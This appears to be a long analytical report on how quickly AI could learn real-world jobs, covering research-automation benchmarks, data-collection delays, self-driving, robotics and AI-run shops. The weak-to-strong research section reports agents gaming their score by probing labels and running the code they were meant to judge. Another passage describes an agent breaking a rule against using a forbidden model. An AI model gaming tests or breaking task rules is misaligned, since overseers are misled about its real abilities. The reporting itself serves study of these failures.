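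### Choosing experiments with less computing power

PostTrainBench tests research taste together with the ability to write and debug code, whereas *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them. The AI being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The eight tasks were new and unpublished, and included choosing training data, fine-tuning models and predicting people's preferences. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours overall.

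Twenty-four experts, many of them recently at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure compares how much computing the AI and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the AI needed 20, the AI is twice as efficient.

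Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because results varied widely between tasks. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they were reaching good results much faster. Their final scores relative to the experts' improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

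The transcripts also show a weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Failing to check would do more harm at a plant, where one good month might be luck and nobody can run the same month again.

Davidson's argument depends on AI inventing a much better learning algorithm, and TasteVal offers little evidence on whether it can. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to make trying a new idea worth the risk.

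### Nine agents on one research problem

Anthropic gave AI agents a problem closer to open research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Training an AI to manage a factory could pose a similar problem, because the people or models available to grade it might be worse at the job than it could become.

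The agents tried to increase a quantity called the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best score − weak teacher's score)

Here the student is the strong model trained on the weak model's judgements, and the best score is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

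Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task of predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They did better when people gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much poorer on coding. They also applied one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems and a different set of preference data. The score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they used the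 method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's initial guesses.

This is mixed evidence for Davidson's claim that learning algorithms generalise well. One of the two methods transferred to both new subjects, but mathematics and coding are far closer to the original task than factory work is. The failures fit his caveat about specialised algorithms, although nobody seems to have known beforehand which method was too specialised.

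The score of 0.97 probably overstates how much the agents discovered. They could submit as many answers as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. The success on new data is therefore more informative than the original score.

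### When nobody supplies the score

The dispute is about jobs that have neither a reliable test nor a collection of suitable data. The research tests supplied at least one of these:

| Test | Ready-made score? | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Yes | Agents found or generated it |
| TasteVal | Yes | Supplied, with internet access |
| TasteVal with the score withheld | No | Training data supplied, with internet access |
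| Weak-to-strong research | Yes, with unlimited submissions | Supplied, with a weak model's judgements |

Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from the AI on four of their tasks. The AI knew that a hidden test existed, but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had the score when they worked, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage.

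When the models worked without a score, they built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, but the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. An automated researcher would have to build its own tests for most new jobs, but Opus 5.0's approach only works if someone has published suitable data.

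Agents have done worse when the research question was open. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to tackle the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs and were slow to abandon dead ends. A second model made the same kinds of mistakes.

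The result comes from only two papers, but it supports the criticism in an accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. Owen (2026) also answers "no" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from a new test called InnovationEval.

Models also struggle to judge research before anyone knows how it will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between people. Experienced researchers' preferences are an imperfect guide to which research would succeed, since they disagree with each other on almost a quarter of the pairs.

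### How a learning curve works

An automated researcher with a good test would still need data, and the amount depends on sample efficiency. A simple learning curve describes this:

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* is the number of examples, *a* sets how high the curve starts, and *b* sets how quickly the error falls. Real curves often flatten before reaching zero, but this version still shows why reliable performance can take so much data.

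Suppose an AI makes a poor decision in 40% of situations at a plant after learning from 1,000 examples, and *b* is 0.25. To halve its error, it needs 16 times as many examples, because 16 to the power of 0.25 is 2. It therefore needs 256,000 examples to reach 10% and about 66 million to reach 2.5%.

A better algorithm could help in two ways. It could get 16 times as much out of every example, which divides all these numbers by 16. Or it could make the curve steeper, for example by doubling *b* to 0.5:

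| Error | Original algorithm | 16 times as much from each example | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 examples | 63 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 256,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2.5% | 65.5 million | 4.1 million | 256,000 |

The two improvements look equally good at 10% error, but the one with the steeper curve needs only a sixteenth as many examples as the other to reach 2.5%. A company that tested new algorithms only up to moderate skill could easily choose the wrong one for a job where mistakes injure people.

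Earlier experience also changes the curve. Someone who has managed a warehouse makes fewer mistakes at first in a factory, even if they learn no faster after that. A low starting error therefore shows that a learner has useful knowledge, but not that its learning algorithm is efficient. Forethought, crediting Tom Cunningham, suggests that weak sample efficiency and weak transfer are closely connected because both make AI perform badly where there is little data.

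Comparisons between people and models have the same problem. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20. A model trained on 100,000 times as much text, the low end of Davidson's estimate, would need 22 trillion words. But that text would also cover far more subjects than any 20-year-old has heard or read about. The gap in words needed per subject may therefore be smaller than the totals suggest, though breadth probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

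### Less computing is not the same as less data

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a sixth each year. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

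These gains don't show that models need less data. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each word × number of words

Training a network that uses 100 billion weights for each word on 10 trillion words takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Engineers can replace it with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its weights for each word. If the new network uses 10 billion weights for each word and performs equally well, training it takes a tenth as much computing but the same 10 trillion words.

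A company can also get by with less data by using more computing power, for example by training on the same records several times. This would suit factory work, where records are scarce and computing power is easier to buy. TasteVal measures efficiency by computing power. An AI that finds a good method with half as many hours of experiments hasn't necessarily found one that learns from half as many examples.

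Better data also produces gains that can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. In a small example, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on different selections of agent sessions, changing only the data. The model scored 30.7% on a shorter version of PostTrainBench when they selected sessions only for how sensibly the agent had behaved, and 26.1% when they selected only for whether the model the agent trained had improved. Requiring both raised the score to 53.3%.

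This experiment involved a few hundred sessions of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the sixfold yearly gain in training whole models comes from data and how much from algorithms. Davidson accepts that better data may account for a large share, which matters for tasks with little data. For example, a company can train a better model on less text by filtering 100 trillion words down to the best 10 trillion, but it must have the 100 trillion first, and nobody has that many about managing plants.

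The split matters a lot to Davidson's argument. At the current pace, models would close a 100,000-fold to million-fold gap in about six to eight years if the data needed for a given skill fell sixfold every year, and in 17 to 20 years if it only halved. Davidson expects an intelligence explosion to compress many years of progress into one, so the gap could close quickly at either rate. But if nearly all of the past gains came from better data and cheaper computation, speeding up that kind of progress wouldn't by itself produce an AI that learns from little data.

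Forethought's summary defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computing and less data, but Davidson is unsure how much progress there has been in reducing the data needed.

### Learning during the job

Models have become better at learning a new task within a session. On ARC-AGI-3, AI agents play games they have never seen, and the score depends on how efficiently they work out the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in August 2026, while the next-best model scored 7.8%. This is some of the better evidence for Davidson's view, because memorised knowledge helps less with an unfamiliar game. It also suggests that such learning can improve a lot between models, although the games are far simpler than a plant.

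A plant manager also needs to learn from one attempt to the next, which seems harder for models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and have the chance to learn from their earlier mistakes. As of July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they were learning from them.

Models can also lose track of what was in their context during long sessions. Rank and colleagues describe an agent that noted, about two and a half hours into a PostTrainBench run, that the rules forbade using an OpenAI model to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after many failed attempts, it used one anyway. They think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. The agents that worked for six days on open research questions also drifted from their instructions. A factory AI that learned a safety rule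 only from its context could forget it in the same way.

One way around this is to train the model so that its weights store what it learned in context. Forethought mentions a promising technique called on-policy self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. For example, one copy could have the plant's manual in its context while another attempted the work without it. Training would then make the second copy's decisions more like the first's. If this worked reliably, a model could retain what it learned during a shift without needing thousands of new examples. But it would also retain anything it had learned incorrectly, so someone would still have to check.

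### Practice that AI systems generate

One of Forethought's examples of promising work on synthetic data is EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play each. It built a model of how each game worked and used it to predict the results of different moves. It needed roughly as much play as a person might, which shows that AI can be highly sample-efficient in some settings. However, a short period of play was enough to model an Atari game because the same few situations keep recurring, whereas two hours at a plant might not include a serious breakdown.

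Forethought notes that synthetic data often works better for language models with some human data mixed in. Gao and colleagues treated training data that was more than 90% synthetic as a warning sign in their agents' work. They found it in 22 of 100 sessions, and extra guidance reduced the number only to 18.

Their own project nevertheless succeeded with synthetic data. AI agents produced every session they used for fine-tuning, and this worked because they could throw out the bad sessions. Even with the extra guidance, only 56% were good enough to keep, and one of the main checks was whether the agent's trained model had improved on a test. An AI that generated thousands of imaginary factory shifts from a few weeks of real ones would need a similar check. It could discard shifts that broke the laws of physics or contradicted the plant's manuals, but it couldn't check the operators' behaviour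 without records from a real plant.

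## How long it takes to gather the data

Any company that needed records from real plants would have to collect them. More money or more AI researchers would speed up some of that work, but nobody can shorten the wait to see how a decision turns out.

### The parts of the delay

Suppose an AI company wants a model that can manage an industrial plant. It first finds out what its current model gets wrong, perhaps by asking experienced managers to criticise the model's plans. It then needs a plant owner's permission to record the work or to let the model do some of it. The recording or trial takes time, and the results can take longer to appear, because skipping a repair in March might not stop a machine until June. The company then trains the model on the data it has gathered and tests it before anyone relies on it.

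Once is rarely enough. A model that has learned not to run out of steel may start ordering too much of it, and the company can't collect data on the new mistake until the model makes it. If every round of practice builds on the results of the previous one:

delay = number of rounds × (feedback time + training time)

The formula leaves out finding the gap, getting access and the final test, which a company might have to do only once. Here is the delay for some invented numbers:

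| | Feedback after a day | Feedback after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, a week of training in each | 80 days | 10.2 years |
| 10 rounds, a day of training in each | 20 days | 10 years |
| 3 rounds, a week of training in each | 24 days | 3.1 years |

Cutting training from a week to a day makes the first job, ordering bread, four times faster, because a café knows by closing time whether it had enough. It barely speeds up the second job, supply contracts. Needing fewer rounds helps both jobs equally, and a more sample-efficient learner might need fewer because it could learn from one bad year what would otherwise take two.

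Running copies of the model at 1,000 plants gives the company more results in each round and lets it try many approaches at once, which may save some later rounds. But if the results take a year to arrive, each round still takes a year. The company could also start a new version every month instead of waiting, but the first version to benefit from a full year of results would start in the second year.

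Training on an early sign of the result can also save time. A supplier's first late delivery might predict how the whole contract will go. The company would have to check this against old contracts, or against some new ones once they finish.

### What 1,000 people could record in four months

Forethought estimates how quickly AI companies could collect data if the whole world cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. Within four months, they would record 300 years' worth of experience.

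The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people working for four months each would do 333 years of work. At 40 hours a week, they would record about 680,000 hours.

The US government's Standard Occupational Classification, last revised in 2018, lists 867 detailed occupations. Recording 1,000 people in each for four months would require 867,000 people, about half of one per cent of the US workforce, and would capture 289,000 years of work. Paying each volunteer an extra $10 an hour would cost about $6 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. Everyone would record at the same time, so gathering all the data would still take only four months.

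The official categories are broad, though. Industrial production managers have a single entry, whether their plants make bread or jet engines. If every occupation had ten versions that needed separate recordings, the project would involve 8.7 million people. That wouldn't take longer in principle, but it would be much harder to organise.

The recordings would also be enough for an AI that learns much less efficiently than a person. Each person would work about 85 shifts in four months, or 85,000 shifts in total per job. The invented trainee from earlier learned to run a plant in 200 shifts. An AI could therefore need about 400 times as much experience as a person and still have enough, which makes Forethought's plan more robust than it looks. Today's language models would still be far too inefficient, since they learn from at least 100,000 times as much text as people do.

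The plan's weakness is that no recording lasts longer than four months. If a decision takes one month to show its effects, the recordings capture the results of about three-quarters of such decisions. If it takes three months, they capture a quarter. If it takes a year, they capture none, even with a million people recruited instead of 1,000.

Companies could fill some of this gap from their archives. A recording made this year might show the effects of a contract the plant signed two years ago. The company would have the contract on file, but probably not a record of the bargaining that produced it.

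An AI could also learn how a long process unfolds by combining recordings of people at different stages of it. One recording might show a new product line falling behind schedule in its first four months, and another might show what happened to a different line that was already behind. Reinforcement learning systems often do something similar when they learn to predict the final result from the situation halfway through. This method works when the important facts are visible by then, but some problems, such as a flaw in a contract clause, often aren't.

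A better reason for optimism is that experienced people have already done much of the waiting. A manager with 20 years in the job insists on certain contract clauses because she has seen what happens without them. An AI that copied her would benefit from those 20 years even if it never saw a contract go wrong. But copying would make it only about as good as the best managers it copies. To do better than them at slow jobs, it would have to try something different and wait for the results.

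### Whether companies would share their records

Companies might not share their data, and Forethought is more uncertain about this than about the recording time. A manufacturer's profits may depend on knowing how to run its machines better than its competitors do, and an AI trained on its records could help those competitors. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

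One of Forethought's replies is that an AI company could pay enough to change the owner's mind. Suppose a plant's know-how is worth $50 million in future profits to its owner, and an AI trained on it would save 1,000 other plants $1 million each. The AI company could offer the owner $100 million, perhaps in its own shares, and both sides would be much better off.

Forethought acknowledges that some chief executives would refuse because they want to run their own business, or would hold out for a bigger share. Reed thinks organisations with valuable data have far more bargaining power than they realise, and says Ukraine is already using its bargaining power. How much they have depends on how easily an AI company could get similar data elsewhere. Few others have battlefield data like Ukraine's. But if an AI company needs records from any 30 of 1,000 similar bakeries, no single bakery can demand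 much. Better learning algorithms would weaken most owners further, because the AI company would need data from fewer of them.

Forethought's other reply, which it finds more convincing, is that a company could make an exclusive deal to train the AI on one manufacturer's data and have it work only for that manufacturer. This protects the manufacturer, but plants then can't pool what their AIs learn. In the earlier example of a slow learner, practising at 30 plants instead of one cut the wait from years to about two months. Exclusive deals would therefore work best for an AI that already learned almost as quickly as a person.

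Employees who expect to lose their jobs because of a recording may also refuse to make it, or leave out the tricks that make them good at their work. Some recordings would need consent from other people, such as patients filmed by a nurse's camera. Forethought accepts that legal barriers could delay some uses of customer data, though it doubts they would matter much.

It predicts that competition will overcome most of this resistance, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, the others will struggle to hold out. That is plausible for bakeries but less so for a public hospital or a water company, which can refuse AI for years without losing customers to a rival.

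Forethought guesses that, after a software intelligence explosion, AI would need no more than a year to learn most of the work in competitive industries. In jobs with quick feedback, a year allows dozens of rounds of practice. When feedback takes a year, it allows one at most, so the AI would have to learn mainly from archives and by copying experienced people. At least in slow jobs, then, AI seems more likely to match human workers within a year than to greatly surpass them.

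AI companies have started to buy data, but so far mostly data that avoids the problem of access. OpenAI's Project Mercury hired former bankers, so it didn't need a bank's permission to record employees. Forethought reports that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crdowdsourced work to demonstrations by qualified experts. Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, in a deal that also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta. Mechanize builds practice tasks from existing software.

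Similarly, an AI company could hire former plant managers to explain how they would handle a breakdown, but they would no longer have access to the plant. This kind of data is also expensive. At Project Mercury's reported rate of $150 an hour, 1,000 people working for four months would cost about $100 million. Doing this for all 867 occupations would cost about $88 billion, roughly 15 times as much as paying people a bonus to record the jobs they already have, which requires their employers' permission.

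AI companies could also avoid asking by running their own plants, as Reed acknowledges, but they would still have to wait for the results of their decisions.

### Weather forecasting

An AI can learn a task without waiting for new data if enough records already exist, as they did for weather forecasting. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of records from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The training took about four weeks on 32 chips. GraphCast then beat the centre's main conventional forecast on 90% of the 1,380 measures compared. In February 2025, the centre began running its own AI forecasting system alongside its conventional one.

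The records are more useful than their length in years suggests, because they give a complete picture of the global atmosphere at regular intervals. The centre produces them by combining observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations with a physics-based model that fills in the gaps. Researchers could also test a ten-day forecast almost immediately, by training on some years of the records and checking the predictions against later ones.

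Algorithms therefore determined how long this took. The data had been available for years before anyone designed a neural network that could use it well. An automated AI researcher could probably have designed one much sooner, and could do the same in any other field with a similar archive.

Weather forecasting has a kind of archive that few other jobs have, partly because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Whatever GraphCast predicts for a day in 2018, the archive contains the right answer. A plant manager's decisions change what happens next, so a plant's archive shows only the results of the decisions that managers made. If they always repaired a machine at the first sign of trouble, the archive can't show how long it would have kept running without the repair. Banks have the same difficulty with loans, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

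A plant's archive would be most useful for forecasting, such as predicting demand or when a part will wear out, and less useful for deciding how to respond to the forecasts.

### Self-driving cars

Driving had no such archive. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in a small area near Phoenix. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel.

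Driving has taken AI longer to learn than the delay formula predicts. The formula gives a short time because most driving decisions have very short feedback times. A driver who brakes too late, for example, finds out within seconds. But the formula only works if each round contains the situations the AI needs to learn from, and the most important situations on the road are rare. A car might drive for months before a child runs out from behind a van.

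Rare events also make it slow to prove that a car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

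A fleet of 2,500 cars would need only six months, but few regulators would allow that many unproven cars on the road at once. Waymo had to start with a few cars because it hadn't shown that they were safe, and with so few cars, it took longer to gather the evidence.

This part of the delay would remain even if a car learned as fast as a teenager. A teenager gets a licence after a short test, without having to prove anything about deaths per mile, but people might reasonably expect more of a driver whose copies all make the same mistake. The same delay would apply to an AI that runs industrial plants. If a well-run plant has one serious accident every 50 years, then by RAND's method the AI would have to run plants for about 150 years in total without a serious accident to show that it was at least as safe. With 30 plants, that would take five years, however quickly the AI had learned the job.

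By 2021, Waymo reported driving about 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion miles in simulation, or 1,000 simulated miles for every real one. Engineers could take a near miss that a car had recorded and replay it with a faster cyclist or a wetter road. Simulation can therefore multiply real experience, but Waymo still needed the real miles to find situations worth replaying and to check that the simulated cyclists behaved like real ones.

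Self-driving car companies needed data to get permission to operate, but they also needed permission to gather the data. Better algorithms would also have helped, as the teenager's 20 hours of practice suggest. For an AI plant manager, the closest equivalent to Waymo's approach would be to run a few plants under close human supervision and replay every near miss in a simulator.

### Robots

Robotics has far less recorded experience than driving. People already drive cars, and adding cameras costs little, whereas somebody usually has to operate a robot specifically to collect data. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 76,000 demonstrations from robot arms that people controlled remotely. Fifty people took 12 months to collect about 350 hours of demonstrations.

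Recording human hands would be much faster. A thousand people wearing suitable gloves could produce more than 350 hours of recordings in half an hour. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes one such glove, Meta's Tactus, which is thin and knitted. It measures how hard each fingertip presses and tracks the hand's position even when an object hides it from the camera. A head camera can't do either, so gloves would make Forethought's recording plan considerably more useful for manual work. But a robot's hand has different joints, strength and sense of touch, so a robot that copies a person's movement might drop the part.

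Simulation avoids the need for people. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), an OpenAI team gave a simulated hand about 13,000 years of practice, then transferred the trained network to a real hand. They kept varying the simulation's details, such as the friction and the size of the cube, so that reality would seem like one more variation. The real hand solved the most thoroughly scrambled cubes 20% of the time. This work is old and the result was unreliable, but it is impressive evidence that a physical skill can carry over from a simulation.

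AI systems can now do some of the engineering involved. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote the program that scored a simulated robot's attempts and chose how much to vary the physical conditions. Robots trained this way performed about as well in reality as those whose training people had designed. One four-legged robot learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball. An automated AI researcher could presumably set up thousands of such simulations.

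But it would have to know what to vary. Friction and weight are obvious choices for a robot walking on a ball, and physicists understand both well. A bag of flour that sags when lifted, or a cable that catches on a shelf, is much harder to simulate. If the researcher doesn't know about the cable, varying the friction won't prepare the robot for it.

General-purpose models have also started to do well in simulated robotics. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran both tests. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists this kind of progress alongside improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. If Fable 5.2 had little practice with robots, its score is good evidence of transfer, but outsiders don't know how much practice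 it had.

A simulator can also pause while a model thinks, unlike the real world. Clark describes Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks in which slow decisions lead to failure. GPT-6 Astra did best when the clock kept running, with a pass rate of 36%. When the clock paused for models to think, those that reasoned at length had pass rates closer to 70 or 80%. These tasks don't involve robots, but the results suggest that a high score in a simulation that pauses could overstate how well a model would do beside a moving conveyor belt.

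The main constraint depends on the task. For walking, simulation has removed much of the need for real-world data. To handle soft or awkward objects, robots need both better hands and more practice using them. Collecting data from that practice on physical robots requires many working robots, which AI researchers can't produce by writing better code. These constraints wouldn't stop an AI from managing a plant staffed by people, since it could tell them what to do.

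### A café and two shops

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has tried that arrangement on a smaller scale. Its AI manager, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm and sends instructions to human baristas through a messaging service. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona, which used Google's Gemini, got permits for outdoor seating, set up accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. But it was bad at the daily routine. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

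The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup, and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

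Ordering bread has a feedback time of one day, so a manager that learned from each day's sales would have had about 200 rounds of practice by then. A shortage of feedback can't explain the early mistakes. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona forgot its past orders once they dropped out of its context. If so, Mona couldn't reliably learn from the useful data the café produced each day.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has had similar trouble. Its AI manager, Luna, started with $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but placed large, unnecessary orders and made scheduling mistakes. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a reporter's visit in September, when the shop had no customers and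 was losing money fast. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

Poor memory doesn't necessarily explain the lack of customers. Many new cafés and shops lose money under human managers, and nobody ran an identical café for comparison. It can also take months to learn whether a menu change brings people back, and Luna's lease covers only three Christmas seasons to learn from.

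An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, went better on its second attempt. In the first, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic says the shop lost money and that employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with more elaborate software, and expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, though people could still manipulate the AI and it still ran into legal problems.

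The improvement took months, and the model probably learned little from running the shop. Anthropic replaced the model with better ones and gave it better tools. This modestly supports Davidson's view that progress made in a data centre can be useful outside it. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the tools. An office shop whose customers all work for the same company is also an easier business than a café on a Stockholm street.

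Algorithms are the main constraint in these businesses, at least for routine decisions. Andon Labs has permission to run them, people do the physical work, and each day produces new data. The manager needs to remember what it did and do better next time. If AI researchers solved that problem, the café could become a good place for an AI to learn quickly.

### Freelance projects

AI has improved much faster at self-contained work on a computer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a real freelance project at least as well as the professional a client paid to do it. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the index's 240 projects, which cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project.

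When the index was released, the best AI succeeded at 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, about twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The leading score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. AI companies may have collected data on this kind of work, or skill at coding and using a computer may have carried over to it. In either case, gathering the data didn't take decades. Part of the gain came from a better set-up. In the July tests, models could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

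The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional would need for a project increased. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished other work in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will master this mixture of work. Success seems to depend more on whether a model can see, hear or operate what the project requires than on the project's length.

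Testing the work turned out to be a bottleneck of its own. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. Its designers adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate on earlier models, and then gave it work by two newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by AI judge |
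|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting it, and AI systems are still bad at that sort of work.

This is a milder form of the problem Reed predicted for isolated laboratories. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use it to tell which of two versions was better. But it greatly exaggerated how good the new models were. A company that relied on it might stop collecting data while most of its model's work was still unacceptable. People would have to check the judge against each new generation of models, which would probably add days or weeks to every round, not years.

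Freelance projects also leave out much of what an employee does. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. A client has already decided what the ring or the floor plan should look like and gathered the necessary files.

Epoch AI tested this difference on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers a later test of six models including those two, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

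Some of what those models lacked may be general skill, which better training could provide for every workplace at once. The rest is knowledge of one workplace, such as which colleague to ask and what the organisation considers good enough. Recordings of the same job elsewhere couldn't supply that knowledge, however many there were. An AI would have to learn it by shadowing the person who does the job, and could learn no faster than that person worked.

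## How forecasts and safety rules count the delay

The AI 2027 forecast does not separately account for this kind of waiting. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how many years people would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help, then divided that number by how much they thought AI would speed up the research.

### AI 2027's milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones. A superhuman coder can do the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than any person. Artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human experts at every cognitive task.

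They roughly measure "vastly better" by the gap between a typical researcher at a leading company and the best one. From a survey of eight people who had worked at such companies, they estimate that the best researchers get about 3.25 times as much progress as the median ones from choosing experiments well. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best person, or about ten times as good (3.25²).

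This table gives their median estimates for each step:

| Step | Years people alone would need | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

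The speed-ups come from small surveys and a lot of judgement. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a company whose staff work 30 times as fast on the same supply of chips. Each hour of thought then has a thirtieth of the computing power, which they estimate would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of its former level, so the company would move about seven times as fast overall. They multiply this by 3 for 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. Then they take off roughly half, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. This gives a speed-up of 26, and a second method gives 24. The estimate therefore allows for a shortage of chips, but not for time spent waiting on suppliers or machines.

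### From AI research to everything else

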